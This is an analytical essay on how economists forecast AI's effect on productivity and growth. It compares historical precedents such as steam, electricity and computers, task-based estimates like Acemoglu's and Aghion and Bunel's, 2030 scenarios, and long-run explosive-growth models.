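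The idea of a general-purpose technology explains both the delay and the eventual size of the gains, but economists have applied it very freely. Lists of these technologies now include the waterwheel, lasers, the factory system and mass production. David and Wright worry that history may be too short for so many revolutions. If almost any important invention can qualify, classifying AI as a general-purpose technology is little help in predicting how much it will add to growth.

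The delay can also be much longer outside the country where an invention first appears. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, although they adopted newer ones sooner. These lags measure the time until a technology arrives, not the time until it raises productivity. American factories had electric motors by 1883, so their long wait for higher productivity came after adoption had begun.

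*The Productivity J-Curve*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, offers an explanation for this second kind of delay. To use a new technology well, firms have to retrain staff, reorganise work and develop new products. This is investment, since firms give up output now to produce more later. But most of it doesn't appear as investment in the national accounts, so statisticians count the cost but not what the firms have built.

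Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and work out how to use a new technology. The company produces 90 units of goods each year, plus 10 units' worth of better methods that nobody measures. In the third year the ten return to production, and all 100 workers together make 110 units.

| Year | Goods | Unmeasured investment | Measured productivity | True productivity |
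|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 110 | 0 | 110 | 106 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then jumps by 22 percent, a path shaped roughly like a J. The year 3 figure is too high because it includes the ordinary return on the 20 units the company has invested in its new methods. If investments normally earn 20 percent a year, that return accounts for 4 of the 10 extra units, and only the other 6 are a real gain in productivity. The official figures therefore understate productivity at first and overstate it later.

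Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson inferred the size of this hidden investment from the stock market, where firms that had bought a lot of computer equipment were worth more than their measured assets. After correcting for hidden investment related to computer hardware and software, they estimated that the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 was almost 16 percent higher than the official figure.

The J-curve makes low productivity growth during a technology boom hard to interpret. Slow growth is consistent with a later surge but isn't evidence that one is coming, because a firm that is reorganising successfully can look the same for years as one that is wasting its money. David, who was optimistic about computers, acknowledged that higher productivity was not assured and that companies could spend heavily on "blind alleys".

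### Is AI following the same path?

People have taken up AI much faster than they took up computers, partly because they could use it on devices they already owned. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans in August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT, and found that about 40 percent of adults under 65 had used generative AI. The personal computer had reached about 20 percent three years after IBM launched its first model, and the internet had reached about the same share two years after it opened to commercial traffic.

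Businesses have also adopted AI quickly, but most report no gain in productivity so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). They found that 69 percent of the firms were using AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

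The 69 percent is not directly comparable with the historical figures for electricity. Those figures measure the share of factory power that came from electric motors, so a mill with one small motor hardly affected them. The AI figure counts adopters, so a firm that uses AI for a few emails counts as much as one that has rebuilt its operations around it. In 2024, Bick and his co-authors estimated that American workers used generative AI in at most a few percent of their working hours. By that measure, AI use then was closer to electricity use in 1900 than in the 1920s.

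Executives expect larger effects soon. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed predicted, on average, that over the next three years AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent, raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. The predicted productivity gain is a little under 0.5 percentage points a year. If that held for the whole economy, AI would already be adding more to productivity growth than steam did at its peak, and nearly as much as electricity did between 1899 and 1929. But most of the people making these predictions had not yet seen any effect.

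The latest US statistics look better than the survey answers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the highest in six years. Quarterly figures are unreliable, however, and the first estimate was 3.6 percent, as reported in the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Productivity grew by 2.4 percent over the full year to that quarter.

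Since late 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent over the previous business cycle. This increase is weak evidence of an effect from AI, because the period began three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic. The recent rate is also only slightly above the average of 2.2 percent since 1947, and total factor productivity growth in 2025 was slightly below its average since 1987.

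Most economists attribute little of the recent growth to AI. Kishtainy calls its contribution to productivity "modest" so far. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, review studies of its effects and conclude that any effect on the whole economy is hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations. The economists they surveyed expect growth to stay close to its recent trend, and their reasons include slow adoption and the history of general-purpose technologies.

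By early 2026, most firms seem to have been using AI without having reorganised much around it, like the mills that bought a motor and kept their shafts. A J-curve could also be hiding the gains, but this seems less likely. If firms across the economy were putting a lot of effort into reorganisation, many executives should have noticed output per worker falling, at least for a time, but nine in ten noticed no change in either direction.

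### How good a guide are three cases?

Three technologies are a very small sample, and the trend towards shorter delays depends on the starting date chosen for each. Steam took about 90 years to raise productivity, electricity about 45, and computers under 30 if counted from the microprocessor. Kishtainy suggests that, if AI follows the example of computers, it will raise productivity even sooner. But counted from the first electronic computers of the 1940s, computers took about 50 years, as long as electricity. AI could be four years old, counting from ChatGPT, or seventy, counting from the 1956 research programme that gave the field its name.

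Economists also study these technologies because they succeeded. All three produced large gains after a slow start, but nobody would have written about the dynamo as a lesson for computers if electricity had failed. David recalls that the atomic age began with promises of power "too cheap to meter", yet nuclear power isn't on the usual list of precedents. Neither are the many technologies that disappointed people at first and kept disappointing them. The three cases show that early disappointment can precede a boom, but not how often it does, and they probably make AI's eventual contribution look larger than a fairer sample would.

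Another objection is that AI should spread faster because it is software. Factory owners delayed switching to unit drive partly because they had already paid for buildings full of shafts, but companies can start using a better AI model the day it is released, on computers they already have. This difference helps explain why so many people adopted AI so quickly.

The ease of copying AI software may matter less for productivity. Computer programs were easy to copy too, but research by Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, cited by Crafts, found that some of the gains from them came only after firms had reorganised their work. David counted new skills, forms of organisation, regulations and "habits of mind" among the slow parts of a transition, and software doesn't remove the need for any of them.

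A stronger reason to expect AI to follow a different pattern is that it replaces labour, which is a far bigger expense than power was for factories. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little because driving the machines made up less than a tenth of a factory's costs, and large gains came only with a new kind of factory. Cutting fuel use by a quarter saved less than 1 percent of a factory's costs. In the third quarter of 2026, American businesses outside farming paid workers 52.7 percent of the value of their output, the lowest share since records began in 1947. Even at that share, a typical business that cut labour by a quarter would save about 13 percent of the value of its output, even if it changed nothing else.

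An AI system that could do whole jobs might therefore raise productivity a good deal before firms redesigned anything. In the three years the executives described, AI mostly helped people with parts of their work. Their answers are good evidence that this help had not yet raised productivity much, but weak evidence about what would happen if firms no longer needed the workers.

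## How do economists turn past experience into ten-year forecasts for AI?

To forecast what AI will add to growth, economists must estimate how large the effect will be and when it will come. Some base both estimates on an earlier technology and assume that AI will match it. Others count the tasks that AI can do, estimate how much it saves on each, and add up the savings. Their forecasts range from 0.07 to nearly 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year.

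### Borrowing the size of an earlier boom

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the simplest form of the historical method, comparing labour productivity growth before and during two earlier booms. In Europe, growth rose from 1.8 percent a year in 1899–1913 to 3.1 percent in 1921–1932, as factories converted to electricity. In the United States, it rose from 1.4 percent in 1984–1995 to 2.2 percent in 1996–2007, as firms put computers to use. Based on these increases, they forecast that AI will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, leaving productivity 8 to 14 percent higher than it would otherwise be. They expect the boost to growth to end once the whole economy has adopted AI, so AI would raise the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate.

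To forecast when AI will raise productivity, economists use the delay of about thirty years between the invention of electricity and its productivity gains. Machine learning, in which computers find patterns in data instead of following rules that people write, became the leading approach to AI in the 1990s, so a thirty-year delay puts the productivity boom in the mid-2020s. Counting from the release of ChatGPT instead would move it to the 2050s.

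Subtracting one period's growth from another's attributes the whole difference to the technology, even if other things changed too. This matters little for computers, since Crafts found a similar increase using growth accounting. The estimate for electricity is more doubtful because wages and factory methods changed at the same time. The results also depend on the comparison period. Growth was slower after both booms than before them, at 1.4 percent in Europe and 1.0 percent in the United States. Measured against those later years, the gains would be 1.7 and 1.2 percentage points.

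Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, and his co-authors base their estimate on recent trends in investment in software and similar assets. They expect AI to add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe, according to a talk summary from MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute.

### Goldman Sachs and the timing of the boom

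Economists at Goldman Sachs based their estimate of the size of AI's effect on the tasks it could automate, and their estimate of the timing on history. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. They used a database that describes the work of more than 900 American occupations. They judged that generative AI could automate 13 of the database's 39 types of work activity, up to a difficulty of 4 on a 7-point scale, and they excluded jobs that people do mostly outdoors or with their hands. On these assumptions, AI could do a quarter of American work, including 46 percent of the work in office support and 6 percent in construction. They estimated that this could raise annual labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points for ten years.

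Those ten years start only after "widespread adoption", so the estimate has no start date. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, who wrote the analysis, later gave one in Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*. They note that the productivity booms from electric motors and personal computers came more than a decade after the inventions. The gains appeared in national statistics only once about half of the affected businesses had adopted the technology. Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023) gives the resulting US forecast of 0.1 percentage points of extra GDP growth in 2027 and 0.4 percentage points in 2034.

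The bank's forecast for 2034 is much lower than 1.5 points, partly because adoption takes time. Goldman's earlier forecasts also included some growth from new technology already, so adding all of AI's effect would have counted part of it twice. In addition, the two economists thought that underlying productivity growth was slowing, in which case some of AI's contribution would only offset the decline.

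Goldman Sachs has kept to roughly this view. Its *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) put potential growth, the rate the economy can sustain, at about 2.1 percent a year for 2025–2029, with AI raising it early in the next decade. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the bank still saw no widespread productivity gains. In July, Fortune (2026) described a more cautious reading of history by Peng of Goldman Sachs. She found that the personal computer made productivity worse for four years and left it flat for another four. Gains became statistically significant only in the eighth year, and the boom came 15 years after the computer went on sale. On the same timeline, counted from ChatGPT's release, AI would bring clear gains around 2030 and a boom around 2037. The bank's official forecast did not change.

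The rule that gains appear when half of businesses have adopted a technology is hard to apply to AI, because surveys differ on whether businesses had passed that mark by early 2026. Axios' *AI is not to blame for labor market woes (yet)* (2025) reported Goldman's estimate that 37 percent of companies were using AI, based on a survey of 100 of the bank's investment bankers about their clients. The US Census Bureau's estimate was 10 percent. In a survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues a few months later, the figure was 69 percent.

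Goldman Sachs also used history to forecast investment. Its *AI investment forecast to approach $200 billion globally by 2025* compared AI with electricity and personal computers, which had set off investment booms of up to 2 percent of US GDP. By March 2026, according to Fortune, analysts expected the largest cloud computing companies to invest $667 billion that year, 62 percent more than in 2025. Those figures imply that these companies invested about $410 billion in 2025, twice the forecast for the whole world, though not all of it went to AI. Productivity gains have so far not come faster than the precedents suggested, even though investment has.

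### Adding up tasks

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known estimate of the other kind. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a result that Charles Hulten proved in 1978. Hulten's theorem applies to an efficient economy, in which competition has already moved workers and machines to where they are worth most. It concerns small improvements in particular activities:

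TFP gain = sum over all tasks of (task's share of GDP × fall in the task's cost)

Suppose an economy spends 5 percent of its GDP on bookkeeping, and bookkeeping becomes 10 percent cheaper. The same work now costs half a percent of GDP less, so TFP rises by about half a percent. Firms may respond to the lower price by ordering more bookkeeping, and some bookkeepers may change jobs. But these changes add almost nothing to output at first, because a worker who changes jobs was already producing about as much in the old one. An economist can therefore ignore how firms reorganise and whether AI replaced the bookkeepers or helped them.

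Acemoglu needed four numbers:

1. Tasks that AI could do or speed up considerably account for 20 percent of GDP.
2. Using AI would pay in 23 percent of those tasks. This figure comes from a study of computer vision, the analysis of images by computer. Multiplying 20 percent by 23 percent gives 4.6 percent of GDP.
3. In those tasks, AI saves 27 percent of labour costs. This is the average from two experiments, one with professional writing tasks (40 percent) and one with customer service (14 percent).
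4. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of the cost of the tasks, and AI saves nothing on the rest.

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

After ten years TFP would be 0.66 percent higher, or less than 0.07 points a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success, and AI should save less on work that depends on context. Allowing for that, he lowers the figure to 0.53 percent. His first version, from April 2024, had slightly higher figures of 0.71 and 0.55 percent. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) warns readers not to mistake 0.71 percent over ten years for 0.71 points a year, a figure the blogger would have found plausible.

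*Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption* cites Acemoglu's early estimate that AI would raise GDP by 1.1 percent, including the effect of extra capital, compared with Goldman's 15 percent. Goldman's economists attributed the gap to their assumptions that AI would eventually automate a quarter of all work, more than five times Acemoglu's 4.6 percent, and that the workers it freed would produce something else.

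Acemoglu's estimate covers AI automating more tasks and helping people with the tasks they keep. AI could also improve work that machines already do and create new tasks for people. Acemoglu discusses both possibilities, as does the critique *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, but his estimate leaves them out.

### The same formula, ten times the answer

Two months after the first version of Acemoglu's paper, Aghion and Bunel put their own numbers into his formula and got a TFP gain of 6.8 percent over ten years. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, compares the inputs.

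| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour costs saved | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The largest disagreement is about how much work AI could affect. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from researchers who rated individual tasks, while the 60 percent comes from researchers who looked at the abilities each occupation requires. Ratings of whole occupations tend to give higher figures, because an occupation can count as exposed even when AI can do only part of it. Goldman's analysts, for example, found that AI could automate some of the work in two thirds of jobs, but only a quarter of work overall. Acemoglu's figure seems closer to what the formula requires,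 at least for the AI systems of 2023.

Aghion and Bunel have the better case on whether using AI would be cost-effective. The 23 percent figure describes computer vision at the prices of the time, and applying it to a decade assumes that AI gets no cheaper in that time. The cost of computing had been falling by about 22 percent a year. In the study Acemoglu used, a decline at that rate makes AI cost-effective in about half the tasks within ten years. Changing only this input would raise Acemoglu's total from 0.66 to 1.4 percent.

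The estimates of savings differ because Aghion and Bunel include a third experiment, in which programmers with an AI assistant were 56 percent more productive. Acemoglu leaves it out because the programmers worked on one narrowly defined task. Aghion and Bunel also use the customer service gain measured after several months, about 25 percent, rather than the first month's 14 percent.

Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI could add 0.07 points a year to TFP growth if every input is at the low end of the studies they reviewed, and 1.24 points if every input is at the high end. Their central estimate is 0.68 points. Their historical estimate of 0.8 to 1.3 points is for labour productivity growth, so the two aren't directly comparable. If capital amplifies TFP growth one and a half times, as in Solow's model, 0.68 points of TFP growth becomes about 1 point of labour productivity growth, which is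 within the historical range. This agreement is only weak support for either method, because slightly different inputs would have removed it.

### Other forecasts, and how to check them

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also start from savings on tasks, but they estimate gains for each sector before combining them. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, assumes cautious adoption. An investment firm's chart, Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), lists both results, but it understates Aghion and Bunel's estimate, so its OECD figure may be only approximate.

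| Forecast | Released | Points added to annual growth | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024, revised 2025 | 0.07 | TFP, over ten years |
| Penn Wharton | 2024–2025 | 0.1–0.2 at its peak | Productivity; 1.5% in total by 2035 |
| OECD | 2024 | 0.2–0.5 | Productivity, over 15–20 years |
| Goldman Sachs, path by year | October 2023 | 0.1 in 2027, 0.4 in 2034 | US GDP |
| Aghion and Bunel, tasks | June 2024 | 0.68 | TFP, over ten years |
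| Aghion and Bunel, past booms | June 2024 | 0.8–1.3 | Labour productivity, over ten years |
| Goldman Sachs, after adoption | March 2023 | just under 1.5 | Labour productivity, over ten years |

These forecasts all rest on evidence about AI from 2025 or earlier, and they have changed very little. Acemoglu lowered his slightly, and Aghion and Bunel repeated their historical range in a later newspaper article.

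The forecasts are also hard to test. Goldman's path is the only one in the table that gives a figure for a year as early as 2027, and even an effect of 0.1 points would be too small to detect in the data, since the latest revision to quarterly productivity growth alone was 1.3 points at an annual rate. Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 points a year could therefore be right without the data showing it.

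### Three scenarios for 2030

A more recent model lets users choose how capable AI becomes. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows what different assumptions would mean for the US economy by the start of 2030. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, published the paper through its research institute. The paper describes its results as scenarios, not predictions, and gives them no probabilities.

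In the model, AI affects only the tasks of cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of workers. It does not affect other occupations, such as construction and maintenance, until 2030, because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Within a task, such as contract review, AI may handle some cases while people handle others.

A scenario specifies how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use AI for those tasks, and how much it raises productivity when they do. It also specifies how much of this work AI does alone and how many new tasks appear for people. Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year.

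| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
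| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Hulten's theorem gives a good approximation to the TFP results. In the substantial scenario, labour's share of income is 0.60, AI can affect 0.30 of tasks, and people use it for 0.40 of the cases. The productivity gain of 57 percent enters as its natural logarithm, 0.45:

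0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

This is close to the model's 3.1 percent. GDP rises much more, by 8.3 percent, mainly because firms invest. When machines take over a task, firms need more of them, and by 2030 the capital stock is almost 14 percent larger than it would have been without AI. A forecast of TFP alone would leave out this extra capital and miss more than half of AI's effect on GDP.

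The result therefore depends on how quickly the economy can add capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent above the no-AI path. That gain falls to 21 percent if investors respond much less to higher returns, and rises to 43 percent if they supply any amount of capital at the usual return.

In the extreme scenario, total labour income ends up only 0.5 percent higher than without AI, and nearly all of the extra output goes to owners of capital. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been, and wages elsewhere are 34 percent higher because workers there have become scarce. Unemployment rises because workers take time to move between the two groups of occupations.

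The scenarios all start from the same estimate of AI use in mid-2026. Judging by how people use Claude at work, AI could affect 14 percent of tasks. Korinek and his co-authors assume, based on surveys of firms, that people use it in 10 percent of those cases, so AI contributes to only 1.4 percent of all work. The scenarios diverge mostly after 2027, and Korinek and his co-authors conclude that current data cannot rule out any of them.

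The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's view. The MIT Stone Center converts the three scenarios' TFP gains to 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year, compared with 0.07 for Acemoglu and 0.68 for Aghion and Bunel. Korinek and colleagues compare the substantial scenario with the larger forecasts of 2023 to 2025, including Penn Wharton's. But Penn Wharton's forecast gain of 1.5 percent by 2035 is smaller than the modest scenario's gain by 2030.

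Anthropic sells AI, and the estimate of affected tasks comes from use of its own product. Its commercial interest is unlikely to have decided the results, since the paper covers nearly the whole range of published views and Acemoglu was among the outside economists who commented on a draft. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* also lists criticisms the company has not yet addressed. Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

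### Why faster research adds so little by 2030

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether AI is more like a light bulb or a microscope. The light bulb raised the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate, while a microscope helps people make further discoveries and so can raise growth for longer. Estimates that add up AI's gains across tasks, like Acemoglu's, treat AI as a light bulb. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge this and call their own task-based estimate a possible lower bound, because AI may also help produce ideas.

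Korinek and his co-authors do include research, using Jones's ideas production function. They set λ to 1 and β to 2.86, a value they derive from Bloom and colleagues' work. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research raises the level of technology by only 0.6 percent by 2030.

The effect is small because AI increases research effort only as much as it increases GDP. The model assumes that the country spends the same share of GDP on research with or without AI, so when GDP is about 30 percent higher, research effort is too. Over the final year of the extreme scenario, technology grows by 2.02 percent instead of 1.67 percent, but the extra growth has had little time to accumulate. If research effort stayed at the higher level, technology would end up about 10 percent above its no-AI path, but only after decades.

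The result depends heavily on the assumption about research effort. Suppose AI systems could do enough of scientists' work to triple research effort at the start of 2028. Growth in technology would also triple at first, from 1.67 to 5 percent a year. By 2030, the same equation would put technology about 6 percent above the no-AI path, ten times the effect in the extreme scenario.

The model also has no feedback from research to automation. Each scenario fixes AI's progress in advance, so new ideas make people more productive at everything they do but don't make AI more capable. Korinek and his co-authors say their research effects are therefore "likely a lower bound" and that their model cannot produce a singularity. They also argue that physical tasks, such as running experiments, would hold research back. More than one outside reviewer thought they might be underestimating how much AI could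 speed up technological progress.

### When capabilities change

Most of the task forecasts assume that AI's abilities stay as they were when the data were collected. Acemoglu's main inputs come from studies that appeared in 2023 and early 2024, so his forecast for 2034 largely describes what the systems of that time could do if firms adopted them where doing so was profitable. Aghion and Bunel let AI become cheaper but not much more capable. Goldman's analysts tried a case with "much more powerful AI", but the share of work that AI could automate rose only from 25 to 27 percent, apparently because they kept the same list of 13 activities. Adding robots raised the share to 35 percent.

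Estimates for 2026 suggest that Acemoglu's total is too low. If people use AI in 1.4 percent of their work and it raises productivity there by 35 to 57 percent, as Korinek and his co-authors assume, Hulten's theorem gives a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent by mid-2026, around half of what Acemoglu expected over ten years. But the gain per task is very uncertain. One estimate from conversations with Claude implies that people work about five times as fast with AI, and it is unclear how much of the time saved turns into extra output.

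Hulten's theorem also assumes an efficient economy, and Aghion and Bunel doubt that the market for AI is efficient. A few large technology companies control much of the data and computing power. Aghion and Bunel suggest that similar companies helped end the computer boom by discouraging new competitors, and that the same could happen sooner with AI.

A more basic limit is that the theorem is accurate only for small changes, because it uses each task's share of spending before the change. If a task becomes much cheaper, its share can rise or fall, depending on the elasticity of substitution (σ). For example, if a task accounts for 10 percent of spending and its cost falls by 10 percent, total output rises by about 1 percent whether σ is 0.5, 1 or 2. If its cost falls by 90 percent, the theorem's sum gives a 26 percent rise in output, which is correct only when σ is 1. Output rises by 15 percent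 when σ is 0.5 and by 90 percent when σ is 2.

The error is small in the 2030 scenarios. Even in the extreme one, the simple sum gives a TFP gain of 14.4 percent, compared with 13.4 percent in the full model. The error would become large if AI made a big share of all work almost free. With σ at 0.5, output would rise by only 23 percent even if the task in the example cost nothing, because people would need the other 90 percent of tasks as much as before. Output would have no upper limit if σ were 2. Korinek and his co-authors use 0.5, but they note that published estimates range from below 1 to above it.

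## What does growth before 1800 suggest?

The forecasts described so far use data from roughly the past 250 years, mostly from years when growth in the richest countries was steady. Some economists and forecasters start thousands of years earlier, and over that span growth sped up enormously. Nearly everyone lived close to subsistence for most of that time, so population is a fair stand-in for output. World population grew by about 0.04 percent a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, 0.07 percent a year from then until 1600, and 2 percent a year in the 1960s. Trammell and Korinek argued that the steady growth since 1870 is the exception in this longer history.

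### More people, more ideas

The best-known explanation comes from Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and it describes a loop:

1. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast.
2. Better technology, such as a plough, raises the food supply.
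3. More food supports more people. Because land is limited, population grows until food per person is back near subsistence.
4. The larger population has more ideas, and the loop starts again.

In symbols, A is technology, P is population and g is each person's inventiveness:

growth of A = g × P

growth of P = 3 × growth of A = 3g × P

If a third of income goes to landowners, technology that is 1 percent better can feed 3 percent more people at the same standard of living. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size.

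Growth of this kind leads to a singularity. If a population takes 100 years to double, it then has twice as many inventors, so its next doubling takes only 50 years. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the population becomes infinite after a total of 200 years.

Kremer's population figures roughly follow this pattern. The years below are interpolations between the dates in his table.

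| World population | Reached in about | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 1 | |
| 340 million | 1150 | 1,150 |
| 680 million | 1733 | 580 |
| 1.36 billion | 1878 | 145 |
| 2.72 billion | 1954 | 76 |
| 5.44 billion | 1991 | 37 |

Kremer found that from one million BC to 1990, population growth was about half a percentage point faster for each extra billion people. In 1960 the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a similar curve to 2,000 years of population data. They predicted, presumably in jest, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The world had a little over 8 billion people when that date passed last month.

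Kremer also tested his idea on regions that had lost contact with each other. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World. Larger regions began with more people, so they should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and 4.85 people per square kilometre. The Americas had farming and cities, with 0.36 people per square kilometre. Australians were hunter-gatherers, with 0.026 people per square kilometre, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the bone needle. The four regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area, which would have had a 1 in 24 chance of happening if size made no difference.

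The comparison covers only four regions, which differed in climate and crops as well as size. Kremer's equation also fits the regions' ranking better than their actual population densities. To match the Old World's density in 1500, he had to make the effect of population about six times as strong as in his main estimate. Even then, the equation gave the Americas only a sixth of their estimated density.

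### Why the loop broke

The loop works only while higher output leads to more people. In Kremer's fuller model, this had to end because technology improved ever faster, while population could grow only as fast as people had children and kept them alive. Once technology grew faster than population, income per person rose above subsistence. Richer parents then had fewer children, partly because their time was worth more and education had become more valuable.

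Births per woman worldwide fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, points out that population stopped following von Foerster's curve the year after he published it. If the pattern in the table had continued, population would have doubled in less than 20 years after 1991, but it has grown by only about half in 35 years.

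Davidson argues that AI could restore the loop. Higher output no longer leads to more people, but it still pays for more machines. If machines could replace workers, including researchers, more output would lead to more machines, which would produce more ideas and raise output again.

History supports only part of this argument. Kremer's evidence suggests that more minds produce faster progress, at least when they can share what they learn. It can't show that machines will be able to do a researcher's work, because none could before 1990.

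### A sequence of eras

The economist Robin Hanson sees a few long eras of constant growth with jumps between them, rather than one smooth acceleration. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) used estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad DeLong. DeLong (1998) had combined Kremer's population figures with estimates of income per person. Hanson replaced the oldest figures and fitted three eras to 54 data points going back to two million BC.

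| Era | World output doubles every | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming, from about 4900 BC | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

If a fourth era sped growth up by a similar factor, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought such an era might begin within a century. But the doubling time depends heavily on how he joins the eras. When he added four growth curves together, the next doubling time ranged from two and a half weeks to four years. In the abstract of a later version, he says the evidence only ["weakly suggests"](#) a new era.

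Hanson's forecast for the industrial era has already proved too high. His curve implies that world output would be growing by about 5.5 percent a year around 2020, and that growth would keep rising until output doubled every 6.3 years. Output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7 percent a year. DeLong's series adds about 0.7 points a year since 1800 for new and better products, but this would close less than half of the gap. Any estimate of the size of a third jump between eras is close to a guess, because there are only two earlier jumps to learn from.

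### One curve with random shocks

David Roodman, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, went back to a single curve but allowed for luck. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated this equation from world output between 10,000 BC and 2019:

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is world output, s is a constant and δ mostly accounts for decay, such as equipment wearing out. B measures how strongly growth rises with the size of the economy. Growth is constant on average if B is 0 and rises in proportion to output if B is 1, just as growth rises in proportion to population in Kremer's simple model. Any value of B above 0 can produce a singularity.

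Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55. If we ignore decay and shocks, this means each doubling of output takes 68 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 100 years, output becomes infinite after about 315 years instead of 200.

Starting from the 2019 level of output, the equation implies a 50 percent chance that output becomes infinite by 2047. With other choices of data, that date falls between 2041 and 2060. Under a conventional forecast of 2.5 percent annual growth, the world economy would double between 2019 and 2047.

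Roodman thinks the result could point to much faster growth, most plausibly from AI, or to a collapse, though he does not expect infinite output. When he simulated an economy that uses up natural resources, output shot up and then fell to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest.

### A one in ten chance

In a 2021 Open Philanthropy study, Davidson built on Roodman's work but did not rely on the curve to predict when explosive growth would begin. He put the chance of explosive growth (world growth above 30 percent a year) by 2100 at 10 percent or more. This estimate combines a chance of more than 30 percent that human-level AI arrives early enough with a chance of more than one third that explosive growth follows if it does. He also saw at least a 25 percent chance that growth would slow until the world economy doubled only about every 50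 years.

Estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2100 varied widely even among colleagues. Davidson had earlier put it at about 20 percent, while a draft by Ajeya Cotra put it at 80 percent. News about AI affects this part of the forecast most. Someone who now puts the chance of timely human-level AI at 90 percent, and keeps Davidson's one-third chance for what follows, would get 30 percent overall.

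### How much can ancient figures show?

Researchers infer the world's population in 5000 BC from archaeology and from how many people a given kind of farming could feed. Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since the estimates are often copies or adjustments of earlier figures. Output is even less certain. Roodman assumed an income of $400 per person in 10,000 BC and filled in many later values by assuming that income rose along with population.

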